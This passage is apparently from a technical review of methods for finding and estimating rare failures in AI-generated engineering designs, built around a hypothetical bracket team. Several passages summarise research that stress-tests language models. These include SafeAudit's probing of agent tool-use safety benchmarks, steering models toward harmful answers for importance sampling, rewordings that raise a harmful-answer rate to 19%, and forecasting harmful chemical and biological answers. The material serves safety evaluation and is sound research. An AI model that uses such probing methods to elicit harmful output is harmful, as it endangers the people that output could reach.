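Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, built a search that runs on a laptop and needs no earlier examples of errors. They tested a simulated robot that has to visit numbered tiles in order while avoiding obstacles. One language model generates layouts in batches of four from a description of the robot, the room and the requirements. A different model critiques the layouts, and the first revises them.

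The robot then attempts each layout 50 times. The framework requests similar layouts if the robot succeeds 45 times or fewer, has more than 24 collisions, or reaches less than 75% of the tiles on average. Otherwise, it requests a layout unlike the recent ones.

Hodge and colleagues compared 512 of the framework's layouts with 512 from each of two random methods. The robot succeeded in 82.0% and 79.6% of runs on the two random sets, and less often on the framework's layouts. One of the worst layouts, with obstacles packed around the starting point, caused 89 collisions and 15 timeouts in 50 runs. Because the model describes each layout in words, an engineer can group failures with similar descriptions and look for a common cause.

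The framework usually generated rooms with the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit, while the random methods also produced much emptier rooms. Fuller rooms are harder, so a random method that always used 10 obstacles and 20 tiles would be a fairer comparison. The framework also covered fewer obstacle positions than random placement, and Hodge and colleagues recommend using both.

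A language model can also look for gaps in an existing set of tests. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers*, did this for three benchmarks that test whether AI agents use tools such as email and banking safely. Their system, SafeAudit, works in three stages:

1. A language model lists sequences of tool calls that a user might trigger, works out how each could go wrong and writes test cases for them.
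2. Another step turns the benchmark's own cases into short safety rules, enough to prevent every unsafe action in the benchmark.
3. The agent receives these rules and attempts the new cases. Any case that still leads to an unsafe action counts as uncovered.

In the main experiment, the researchers generated 500 cases for each of 12 environments and tested three older models. The share of uncovered cases ranged from 5.6% to 78%. In 31 of 36 comparisons, SafeAudit had a higher share than two simpler ways of generating cases.

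These percentages depend partly on the agent. In five environments from one benchmark, the share was 6.6–13.4% for GPT-5 and 27.8–46.4% for Qwen3-32B. GPT-5 was better at applying the rules to new situations. The AI judge that labelled actions as unsafe was 91.5% accurate in an earlier test, so its mistakes could account for much of the lowest figures. The share of uncovered cases also levelled off as the researchers added more cases, which could mean that the generator had stopped producing new kinds of cases rather than that few gaps remained.

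The bracket team could audit its 12 checks in a similar way. A language model would go through the bracket's life, from manufacture and fitting to inspection and removal, and suggest what could go wrong at each stage. Engineers would discard the implausible suggestions, model a bracket with each remaining fault and run the checks on it. Any faulty bracket that passes all 12 would reveal a missing check.

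### Searches on generated engineering designs

There seems to be little published work that searches for dangerous failures in AI-generated engineering designs. *WingBench* and Starostina and colleagues used search to find better designs, and Momeni and colleagues recorded faults on a fixed set of tasks.

The closest example comes from computer networks. In *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2025), a language model improved a method that Microsoft uses to route network traffic. The original method sends small flows along their shortest paths and finds the best routes for the rest. The researchers gave the language model the cases where this method did worst compared with the best possible routing, rather than random traffic. But they found these cases only for the original method and reused them for every later version, because most tools for finding bad cases need a mathematical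 model of the method. They could therefore have missed new weaknesses in the later versions. The failures were also inefficient routes, which are not necessarily dangerous.

A bracket generator has a similar problem, since every new specification or seed gives a new bracket with its own weak points. Searching 100 brackets with 40 two-hour simulations each would take 8,000 hours, or about 11 months on one processor core. The team could use quick checks to search across specifications and seeds, and save the full simulations for shortlisted brackets. It should also record what each search varied, the ranges, the score and the number of tests, because "no failures found" means little without those details.

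Most of these methods find new causes of a harm that somebody has already chosen to score. A search for high stress can find a dangerous load angle that nobody listed, but however long it runs, it won't find a bolt that the mechanic can't reach. To find that problem, the team would have to add spanner clearance to the score, and if they knew to do that, they could use a simple geometry check instead.

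## Estimating how common rare and unseen failures are

A search can find a dangerous design, but the bracket team also needs to know how often the generator makes one. For a failure that the team knows about and can measure, such as a stress above the limit, a severity score lets the team estimate this rate with much less testing, because the score also measures how close passing brackets came to failing. The team can't score a kind of failure that has never occurred, so it has to estimate how common unseen kinds are from the kinds it has already found and how often each occurred.

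### The cost of plain sampling

The simplest way to estimate the share of brackets with a known failure is to analyse N random brackets and divide the number of failures by N. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) gives the typical error of this estimate, relative to the true share p, as √((1 − p)/(Np)). If one bracket in 10,000 fails, reducing the typical error to 30% takes about 111,000 analyses, and reducing it to 10% takes about a million. At two hours each, 111,000 analyses would take one processor core 25 years.

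Zuev notes that plain sampling is so robust that engineers often use it to check faster methods. They usually do this with failures common enough to count in a sample.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the tests, then corrects the estimate for the extra failures. It can estimate both the share of generated brackets that fail and the chance that one finished bracket fails in service.

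Suppose a finished bracket breaks in one out of ten hard landings and never in ordinary ones. If one landing in 1,000 is hard, the bracket's chance of breaking is 1 in 10,000 per landing. Simulating 1,000 random landings would produce about one hard landing and probably no failures. If the team instead simulates 500 hard landings and 500 ordinary ones, the bracket will break in about 50 of them. Hard landings make up half of these tests but only a thousandth of real landings, so each failure is given a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimated chance of breaking is then 50 × 0.002/1,000, which is the correct 1 in 10,000. This estimate has a typical error of about 14%, and random sampling would need more than 500,000 landings to be as accurate.

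The general formula for k tests is

estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where p(x) is the real probability of case x, q(x) is its probability in the tests, and h(x) is 1 if the case fails and 0 if it doesn't. Ideally, q would produce only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities, but constructing it would require knowing the answer already. The falsification searches described earlier can at least suggest where to concentrate the tests.

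The method can be badly wrong while appearing precise. If one ordinary landing in 5,000 also breaks the bracket, the true chance is about 3 in 10,000. But there is a 90% chance that 500 ordinary landings include no such failure, in which case the team would still report 1 in 10,000, with a calculated error of 14%.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to estimate how often five language models give a harmful answer to a particular request. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, and sampled answers from that version. Because a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, they could calculate p/q for each one, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. On a benchmark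 of 313 harmful requests, 1,000 answers per request from the unsafe version generally gave the same estimates as 10,000 from the original model. Across all their experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than sampling from the original model, and it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

The evidence is weakest for the rarest answers. If a harmful answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance, plain sampling of 10,000 answers finds one on average, so the reference value is very uncertain. Angell and colleagues also excluded any request for which plain sampling had found no harmful answers.

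They found that rewording a request could greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. For one request to Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the estimated chance was less than one in a million, but the worst of 25 rewordings had a 19% chance. If a bracket generator is equally sensitive, its failure rate on one specification could be a poor guide to the rate on a very similar one.

Angell's method needs access to the model's weights. A team that runs its own diffusion model could do something similar with the starting noise, because it knows the noise's distribution. Teams that rent a language-model agent usually can't see the probabilities they need, but they can still test difficult specifications more often and reweight the results by how often customers order each one.

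### Subset simulation

Subset simulation doesn't require the team to know in advance where the failures are. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced it in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001) and demonstrated it on a model of a five-storey building in an earthquake. It replaces one tiny probability with a product of larger ones. A bracket can't exceed 200 megapascals without also exceeding 155, 170 and 185, so

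P(above 200) = P(above 155) × P(above 170, given above 155) × P(above 185, given above 170) × P(above 200, given above 185)

If each factor is 0.1, the product is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. The team can estimate each factor from a modest sample:

1. Analyse 1,000 random brackets and set a threshold that the worst 100 exceed.
2. Make a small random change to the noise or specification behind one of those 100. Changes that lead to less probable inputs have a lower chance of acceptance, which keeps the sample representative of what the generator produces.
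3. If the new bracket also exceeds the threshold, keep it. Otherwise, count the old one again. Continue until there are 1,000 brackets above the threshold.
4. Set a new threshold at the worst 100 of these and repeat.
5. Once at least 100 of the 1,000 exceed the real limit, stop and multiply the shares.

| Step | New analyses | Threshold (megapascals) | Share above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 155 | 10% |
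| 2 | 900 | 170 | 10% |
| 3 | 900 | 185 | 10% |
| 4 | 900 | 200 (the limit) | 10% |

Each later step needs only 900 new analyses because it starts with 100 brackets from the step before. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) gives the total number of analyses as n + n(1 − p₀)(L − 1), where n is the number of brackets per step, p₀ is the share kept and L is the number of steps. Here the total is 3,700, which takes about ten months of computing instead of 25 years.

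The typical error would be about 19% if all the brackets were independent, but most are variations on the same few, so 30% is more realistic.

The method works best when severity rises gradually. A bolt hole is either present or missing, so no intermediate threshold leads towards a missing one. The method can also favour the wrong kind of failure. The worst brackets in the first step might all have thin ribs, while the ones that break have a misplaced pin hole and look ordinary until the stress is nearly at the limit. The team could lose every bracket with a misplaced hole at the first threshold and get an estimate that is far too low.

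Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied subset simulation to language models in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, calling their method RareTrap. One failure they studied was a runaway answer of at least 20,000 tokens (word fragments), for which the severity score was the answer's length. They generated each prompt from 200 random numbers, which a fixed procedure converted into 40 tokens, so they could vary a prompt by slightly changing its numbers.

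For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and the final estimate was about 0.03%, from 3,700 prompts. For GPT-5.4, two steps and 1,900 prompts were enough to produce an estimate of 1.3%.

Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with plain sampling in four cases. In all four, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. They don't claim to have shown that RareTrap is accurate for much rarer events.

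Their other results point to several problems that a bracket team would share:

- Using a different small language model to turn the random numbers into prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The estimates therefore don't show how often users would get runaway answers. A bracket team's estimate would likewise depend on which specifications it sampled.
- Tied scores can bias the result. A score that counts broken rules would produce many ties, so the size of the worst violation would be a better choice.
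- The open models always gave the same answer to the same prompt, but Claude and GPT-5.4 did not. An agent that designs brackets can also return a sound part on one run and a weak one on the next, which makes the severity score noisy.
- A safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude. In the same way, some brackets will crash the solver and have no stress result, and the team has to decide beforehand how to rank them.

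### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Engineers use extreme value theory to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records, by extending the pattern of the largest floods. The same approach works for brackets. In the table above, one bracket in 10 exceeds 155 megapascals, one in 100 exceeds 170 and one in 1,000 exceeds 185, so the threshold rises by 15 megapascals with each tenfold drop in frequency. A team that had analysed only the first 1,000 brackets could extend this pattern to predict that one in 10,000 exceeds 200.

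That saves another 2,700 analyses but relies heavily on untested assumptions. The figure for one in 1,000 comes from a single bracket, and the pattern may not hold. For example, if one bracket in 20,000 lacks a fillet and has twice the normal stress, a sample of 1,000 has a 95% chance of containing no such bracket, and the other results would give no sign of it.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tested this kind of forecast on language models. For each query, they measured the probability pᵢ of a harmful answer and converted it to a score, ψᵢ = −ln(−ln pᵢ). In many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is close to a straight line, aψ + b, for high enough scores. They fitted a and b to the ten highest scores. About one query in n should score above the worst score expected among n queries, so setting the line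 equal to ln(1/n) gives

ψ = −(ln n + b)/a

For example, the worst of 100 queries might have a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 might have a 1 in 10,000 chance. The formula then predicts a chance of about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues studied 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances using Claude models that are now old. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that accurate, and 34% were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error.

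The average error across all sample sizes was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. Even if every forecast in the 72% was off by a full factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 on average. These forecasts could help a team decide what to test next, but they are too unreliable to justify skipping the tests.

They also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the sample. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when users change their behaviour. Their forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the sample contained.

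### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

Suppose the 12 failure classes from the bracket team's pilot of 4,000 designs contained 38, 25, 16, 11, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 designs. The Good-Turing method uses the number of classes that appeared exactly once, here two, to estimate how often the generator produces a kind of failure that the pilot missed.

To see why, we can remove one design from the pilot and check whether its class appears among the other 3,999. It does unless the design is one of the two one-off failures, each of which would have belonged to a class not seen before if it had come last. This is true of two designs in 4,000, so the chance that the next design belongs to a class not seen before is about 2/4,000, or 5 in 10,000.

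The algebra gives the same result. If class i has probability pᵢ, the pilot misses it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The average share of designs in missed classes is therefore

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The chance that class i appears exactly once is npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all classes gives the average number of one-off classes, f₁. Dividing by n gives

average of f₁/n = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

The two sums differ only by a factor of (1 − pᵢ) in each term, which is close to 1 for a rare class. On average, f₁/n is too high by at most 1/n.

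By this estimate, the batch of 10,000 should contain about five brackets with a new kind of failure. The invented batch contains five dangerous brackets, but a real estimate would rarely be so close, and some new failures would be harmless.

Good-Turing estimates the combined share of all the failure classes the pilot missed, while the zero-failure bound applies to each class separately. Any single missed class probably affects fewer than 3 designs in 4,000, but there could be dozens of such classes.

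### From code-breaking to software testing

Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Ecologists use it to estimate how much of a forest's wildlife a survey has missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to fuzzing by treating each test input as an animal and each behaviour of the program, such as the path it takes through the code, as a species. If a fuzzer hasn't found any errors, every input that would cause one must belong to a species it hasn't seen, so f₁/n also estimates an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals an error.

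Böhme describes other formulas that the bracket team could use. One gives a minimum for the total number of classes, based on f₁ and the number of classes seen twice, f₂:

classes found + f₁²/(2f₂)

For the pilot, that is 12 + 4/2, or 14, so at least two classes are probably still missing. Another formula predicts that, if exactly two are missing, testing a further 4,000 designs should reveal about one of them and reduce the unseen share from 5 to about 2 in 10,000. Ecologists avoid predicting beyond twice the original sample size. Even these figures are rough because the counts are so small. If two classes, rather than one, had appeared twice, the minimum would be 13.

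Böhme tested the estimates on six programs, with ten fuzzing runs of 100 hours each. The estimates were fairly accurate and improved as the runs went on, even though the fuzzer used earlier results to choose new inputs, which the theory doesn't allow for. They apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate and errors that the analysis can detect.

A fuzzer's inputs may be nothing like the inputs a program gets from people. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the same formula to problems that users run into during a trial release. The result estimates the chance that a user will encounter a new defect. This is more useful for deciding whether to release the software, because one defect on the sign-in screen affects more people than ten behind an obscure menu.

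They derive f₁/n by assuming that every defect seen once came from an endless supply of different defects. The share assigned to this supply that best fits the data is f₁/n. Some of the defects seen once will be ordinary ones that happened to appear only once, so the estimate is too high on average. They therefore call it an upper bound, but their own simulation, with 20 equally likely defects, shows that this gives little protection in a single trial.

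| Defects met by users | Average estimate of unseen share | Average true share | Trials in which the estimate was high enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |

With 25 observations, the "upper bound" was too low in almost half of the trials. The 89% in the last row comes almost entirely from trials in which users had already encountered all 20 defects, so the true share was zero and no estimate could be too low. In the other trials, about 11%, at least one defect was still hidden and the estimate was almost always too low.

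The formula also needs the number of times each defect occurred. Public bug lists usually have one entry per defect, no matter how many people encountered it, so nearly every defect would seem to have occurred only once. The bracket team should therefore keep all 38 examples of its most common defect in the record.

### How wrong the estimate could be

The pilot's estimate is based on two designs. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use Good-Turing for another purpose, to link a model's false statements to facts that appear only once in its training data. But they also quote a guarantee that holds for any set of classes, however common or rare each one is. With probability 1 − γ, the estimate differs from the true unseen share by at most

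1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n)

For 4,000 designs and 95% confidence, the error bound is 0.080, or 8 percentage points. The estimate is 0.05%, so up to about 800 of the 10,000 brackets in the batch could have new kinds of failure and still be within the bound. To shrink the bound to the size of the estimate, the team would need a pilot of about 100 million designs.

The true share is very unlikely to be near 8%. Only 3% of the pilot designs were faulty, so failures of every kind that the analysis can recognise, old and new, almost certainly affect less than 4% of designs. A rough calculation suggests a smaller upper limit of 6.3/4,000, or about 16 in 10,000. If pilots like this one contained 6.3 one-off classes on average, only 5% of them would contain two or fewer. Unlike the guarantee, this calculation assumes that the one-off classes are independent chance events.

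The team could reasonably report an estimate of 5 in 10,000, with a rough upper limit of 16 and a guaranteed limit of about 800. A better formula can't fully close the gap between these figures. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas cite a 2019 proof by Mossel and Ohannessian that nobody can reliably estimate the unseen share without assuming something about how rare the rarest classes are.

### What counts as a different kind

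The estimate also depends on how the engineers sort the failures. If they decide that the two one-off failures have the same cause, those failures form a single class, and both f₁ and the estimate drop to zero. If they treat all 120 faulty designs as different, the estimate rises to 120/4,000, or 3%. The engineers therefore need a sorting rule before they start counting. One sensible rule is to put two failures in the same class if a single check would catch both, since the aim is to find out how many designs would get past the existing checks.

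*Blind-spot mass* is a related measure with the same problem. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, define it as the share of real use that falls into situations with fewer than τ examples in the data:

Bₙ(τ) = Σ P(x), added up over every situation x with fewer than τ examples

When τ is 1, this is the share of situations with no examples, which Good-Turing estimates. A higher τ also includes situations with too few examples to trust. The bracket team could use a higher τ to find out what share of orders has fewer than five similar designs in the pilot.

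Pal and colleagues calculated a blind-spot mass of about 95% at τ = 5 for movement data from wearable sensors, and the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. They take the match as evidence of a general problem in machine learning, but both figures depend on how finely they divided the data. For another set of sensor data, the blind-spot mass rose when they divided the same data into 78 situations instead of 14 by adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement.

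Bracket orders would behave the same way. If the 4,000 pilot designs were spread evenly over 20 load directions, each direction would have about 200 examples and the blind-spot mass at τ = 5 would be zero. If the team also distinguished ten sizes and five materials, there would be 1,000 combinations with an average of four examples each, and the blind-spot mass would be about 63%.

The 95% figures aren't Good-Turing estimates either, because Pal and colleagues calculated them from the observed frequencies, which give a situation with no examples a probability of zero. The figures therefore measure how much of the existing data belongs to situations with few examples, and don't account for situations missing from the data.

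They also propose a version that multiplies each P(x) by the harm a mistake would cause. That would suit safety work better, because the ordinary formulas give a scratched surface the same weight as a broken lug. The team would still have to guess the weights for failures it has never seen.

### What the pilot has to get right

Like the zero-failure bound, the Good-Turing estimate leaves out any failure that the analysis can't recognise. If one bracket in ten had no room for a spanner but nobody tried to fit the bolts, the estimate would still be 5 in 10,000. A trial assembly of a few dozen random brackets would almost certainly reveal the problem. If several people examine the same brackets independently, the overlap in their findings can help to estimate how much they all missed.

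The estimate also requires a random sample of what customers order, so the team should exclude failures it found by searching. A quality-diversity search deliberately keeps one example of each kind, so nearly every class would appear once, and f₁/n would reflect how the search works instead of how often the generator fails. Those failures are still worth recording in a separate list and writing checks for.

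## Detecting designs that differ from the validated ones

The Good-Turing estimate suggests that about five of the bracket team's 10,000 designs have a kind of failure that the pilot missed, but it does not identify them. The team can look for them with anomaly detection, which does not require naming the fault in advance. The team gives every bracket an anomaly score, which measures how much the bracket differs from the reference designs, and engineers examine the brackets with the highest scores.

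Comparing new designs with reference designs only works if the reference designs are sound. Suppose the team uses the brackets that passed its checks as the reference, and one in ten of them has no room for a spanner. A new bracket with a bolt that a spanner can't reach would then look normal. The reference set should contain only validated designs, meaning brackets that engineers have fully analysed, assembled and preferably used in service.

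### Distance from the reference designs

Before a program can compare brackets, it has to describe each one with the same list of numbers. These can be dimensions, such as lug thickness, or features that a neural network has learned from the 3D shape. Fan, Bin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization…*, use learned features to decide whether a surrogate that predicts drag can handle a new car. They calculate three scores:

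- the distance to the most similar earlier car
- the average distance to the five most similar earlier cars
- the highest cosine similarity to any earlier car, which compares the proportions of two lists of numbers and ignores their overall size

To set the thresholds, they score each earlier car against all the others. If 2% of the earlier cars score beyond some value, a threshold at that value should flag about 2% of new cars of the same kind. A new car counts as unfamiliar if at least two of its three scores cross their thresholds. The bracket team could set its false alarm rate this way without any dangerous examples.

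Plain distance ignores the fact that some dimensions normally change together. Fan and colleagues therefore also use the Mahalanobis distance,

d = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

where h is the list of numbers for the new design, μ is the average list and Σ describes how the numbers vary together. Suppose heavy brackets usually have thick lugs, with a correlation of 0.9. A bracket that is two standard deviations above average in both mass and lug thickness has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1. If it is just as heavy but its lugs are two standard deviations thinner than average, the distance is 8.9. Both brackets are equally far from the average in plain distance, but only the heavy one with thin lugs is odd.

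A density model estimates p(x), how probable a design x is among the reference designs. The score is −log p(x), which is high for improbable designs.

All these scores depend on which features of the design the numbers describe. If the list contains only the mass, the lug thickness and the height of each rib, a rib that blocks a bolt may not change the score. *GeoQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating surrogate errors, similarly argues that distance is a good guide to reliability only if it follows the directions in which the error changes. The bracket team could calculate separate scores for the shape, the stress pattern and the space around the bolts, although the third would require someone to think about assembly.

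### Uncertainty in a surrogate's predictions

A team that uses a surrogate to predict stress also needs to know when the prediction may be wrong. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues at NVIDIA compared three ways of estimating this in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026).

An ensemble is a group of surrogates that engineers train separately on the same simulations. Suppose five of them predict peak stresses of 179, 180, 181, 182 and 183 megapascals for one bracket, and 150, 171, 187, 198 and 214 for another. The averages are close, but the standard deviation is 1.6 for the first bracket and 25 for the second, so the second needs a solver run. This method can miss an error when all five surrogates predict nearly the same wrong value.

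Dropout produces a similar spread from a single network. The program switches off random parts of the network, makes a prediction, and repeats this many times (20 for the cars in the NVIDIA study).

A Gaussian process assumes that similar designs behave similarly. If the team has one validated bracket, the uncertainty about a new one is s√(1 − k²), where s is the uncertainty without any data and k is the similarity between the two brackets, from 0 to 1. Tangsali and colleagues calculate similarity as

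k = (1 + √5r + 5r²/3) × e^(−√5r)

where r is the distance between the designs, divided by the distance over which the result typically changes. When r is 0.5, the uncertainty is 56% of s. When r is 2, it is 99% of s, so the validated bracket provides almost no information about the new one. Their version also adds a learned estimate of the surrogate's remaining error.

The researchers trained surrogates on 3,252 fastback cars, whose roofs slope down to the tail, to predict air pressure and friction on the body. They tested the surrogates on 100 more fastbacks, 100 notchbacks (which have a separate boot) and 100 estates. The AUC in the table is the chance that a random car of the unfamiliar type gets a higher uncertainty score than a random fastback, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

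| Method | AUC, notchbacks | AUC, estates | Rise in pressure error, estates | Rise in reported pressure uncertainty, estates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.51 | 0.72 | 23.5% | 3.9% |
| Dropout | 0.45 | 0.65 | 18.3% | 2.9% |
| Ensemble of five | 0.56 | 0.88 | 34.6% | 10.8% |

None of the methods could distinguish notchbacks from fastbacks, but this matters less because the pressure error was only about 4–5% higher for notchbacks. The results for estates are more worrying because all three surrogates were clearly less accurate on them, yet their uncertainty estimates rose by less than a third as much as the error.

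Rescaling the uncertainty doesn't fix this. Before rescaling, the 95% intervals on fastbacks contained the correct value 51% of the time for dropout, 68% for the ensemble and 90% for the Gaussian process. The researchers then multiplied each method's uncertainty by factors fitted on 100 other fastbacks, and all three reached about 95%. But the same factors apply to every type of car, so they can't make the uncertainty rise faster on unfamiliar ones.

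In a test on wing sections, researchers rescaled the surrogates' uncertainties on familiar angles between the wing and the airflow, then tested the surrogates at angles up to about 2.5 degrees beyond that range. The Gaussian process's typical errors there were 4.7 times as large as its uncertainties indicated, and dropout's were twice as large as its own indicated. The distance-dependent part of the Gaussian process's uncertainty still distinguished unfamiliar angles from familiar ones well, with an AUC of 0.91. A method can therefore be useful for deciding which designs to send to the solver even when its error estimates are much too small.

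### Round-trip consistency

A generator that can also predict a design's performance offers another kind of score, which compares the prediction with the performance the engineer requested. Diagonal Flow Matching, the method of de Campos and colleagues, has two scores that use this idea.

Like ordinary flow matching, the method turns random numbers into a design, but it also transforms the requested performance values. For a wing section, it starts with 14 random numbers (z) and the requested lift, drag and pitching moment (y). By the end, the random numbers have become the design (x) and the three performance values should be zero, so the flow goes from [z; y] to [x; 0].

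Unlike Diagonal Flow Matching, an earlier method matched some design numbers with performance numbers, so its accuracy depended on the arbitrary order in which the numbers were listed. In one test, changing the order made its average error vary from 0.005 to 0.030. With Diagonal Flow Matching, the error stayed at about 0.0013.

**Zero-Deviation** is the sum of the squares of the final performance numbers. If they are 0.01, −0.02 and 0.01, the score is 0.0006. If they are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, the score is 0.14, a sign that the network has not learned how to handle this request. The program gets this score with no extra computation when it generates the design.

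**Self-Consistency** takes one more calculation. The program keeps the design but replaces the leftover numbers with exact zeros, then runs the flow backwards to get the performance that the model predicts for the design. The score is the squared difference between the predicted and requested performance. If the program kept the leftover numbers, it would reverse its original calculation and return the requested performance, however bad the design was.

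De Campos and colleagues tested both scores on wing sections and on gas-turbine combustors. They described each combustor with six numbers, such as the diameter of the tube where fuel and air mix. The performance numbers were the unevenness of the mixture, the pressure loss and the growth rate of vibrations linked to the flame. They generated one design for each of 1,000 requests, then rejected the 20% with the worst scores. The table shows how much this reduced the average error.

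| Score | Combustors | Wing sections |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-Deviation | 27% | 14% |
| Self-Consistency | 24% | 15% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 8% | 18% |
| Flow-matching loss | 5% | 5% |
| Rejecting the 20% with the largest errors | 49% | 57% |

The flow-matching loss measures how far the learned velocity is from a straight path halfway through. The ensemble did better than the two new scores on wing sections, although the paper's abstract describes the scores as consistently better than ensembles. The best score achieved only about a third to a half of the possible improvement. Learned surrogates, not solvers, calculated the performance of the generated designs, which also limits what "error" means here.

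The scores were much better at detecting requests that no wing section could meet. De Campos and colleagues altered real requests to make three kinds of impossible ones.

| Impossible request | AUC, Zero-Deviation | AUC, ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Negative drag | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| Lift 200–500 times the drag | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Drag too low for the requested lift | 0.988 | 0.826 |

The last row is the most useful for engineers. The requested lift and drag were each within the normal range, but the combination was impossible, so checking each number separately would not have caught the problem.

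For combustors, the researchers chose requests that were unlike the training data but not necessarily impossible. Zero-Deviation had an AUC of 0.99 when the distance to the nearest training example was at least 15% of the normal range, and about 0.75 when it was 2–8%.

These scores could help the bracket team reject a request for an impossibly light and stiff bracket. They wouldn't reveal a blocked bolt, because a bracket can have the requested mass and stiffness and still be impossible to install.

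### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction puts an interval around a surrogate's prediction and guarantees how often the interval will contain the solver's result. The team could do this for peak stress as follows:

1. Choose 99 random brackets that the surrogate has not learned from, and run the solver on each.
2. Calculate the size of the surrogate's error for each bracket and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
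3. Take the 95th smallest error, say 12 megapascals, and report every new prediction as plus or minus 12.

If a new bracket comes from the same source as the 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, whatever the distribution of the errors. With a limit of 200 megapascals, a bracket with a predicted stress of 185 is probably safe, since the interval ends at 197, but one predicted at 192 needs a solver run.

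In *Surrogate-Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design via a Foundation Model—Orchestrated Workflow*, Ito, Katagiri and colleagues (2026) applied conformal intervals to the design of car front ends at Honda. They simulated 1,800 front ends hitting a pedestrian's leg and trained surrogates to predict 13 injury measures, such as the bending of the shin bone, from 10 numbers describing the car. A designer describes the permitted changes to a language model in ordinary words, and a search program looks for shapes that keep all 13 measures below their limits. In one exploration, the program evaluated 500 candidates in seconds and found 35 that passed.

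The intervals for bending ranged from ±18.4 to ±63.6 newton-metres. Ito and colleagues used them to help designers notice candidates close to a limit, but the search accepted any candidate whose predicted values were below the limits. If a predicted value is just below the limit and the errors are equally likely to go either way, the true value has almost a 50% chance of exceeding the limit. A safer search would require the upper end of each interval to be below the limit.

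Each interval also covers only one injury measure. If the errors were independent, all 13 values would fall inside their 95% intervals for about 51% of designs (0.95^13). The intervals describe errors relative to a simulation that replaced the car's structure with simple springs and masses, so they don't include the difference between that model and a real car. Ito and colleagues call the 35 designs "safety-compliant" but report no solver results for them, and they say that selected designs need a detailed simulation.

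This form of conformal prediction gives every design an interval of the same width, even one with an unusual front end. It therefore flags designs close to a limit rather than unusual ones. To flag unusual designs, the team would need a version whose intervals widen as designs become less familiar.

### After an optimiser has chosen the design

The conformal guarantee requires the new design to come from the same source as the calibration designs, a condition known as exchangeability, and an optimiser breaks this condition. The surrogate in the earlier example, with its 5% random errors, would have a 95% interval of about ±10%, which is right for random brackets. But the lowest of its 10,000 predictions was about 19% too low on average, so the interval for that bracket would almost certainly miss the true stress.

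An optimiser can also move into regions where nobody has measured the surrogate's errors. In *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries*, Lei, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,405 wing sections from optimisation runs and measured their distance from a set of training sections. Of these, 99.6% were further away than the 99th percentile of the training sections themselves. The typical distance was almost 30 times as large.

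One way to correct the intervals is to reweight the calibration errors. If a kind of bracket is four times as common among the optimiser's designs as among the calibration brackets, each of its errors counts four times. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (2026) reports a test on viral protein shells that researchers had designed with a model's help. With ordinary conformal methods, fewer than the intended 90% of intervals contained the true value. Reweighting brought the share close to 90%.

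However, *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) reports that the guarantee no longer holds when the weights are wrong, and the guarantees in *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2026) assume that the true weights are known. Reweighting also can't help if the optimiser produces a kind of bracket that is missing from the calibration set, because there are no errors from such brackets to reweight.

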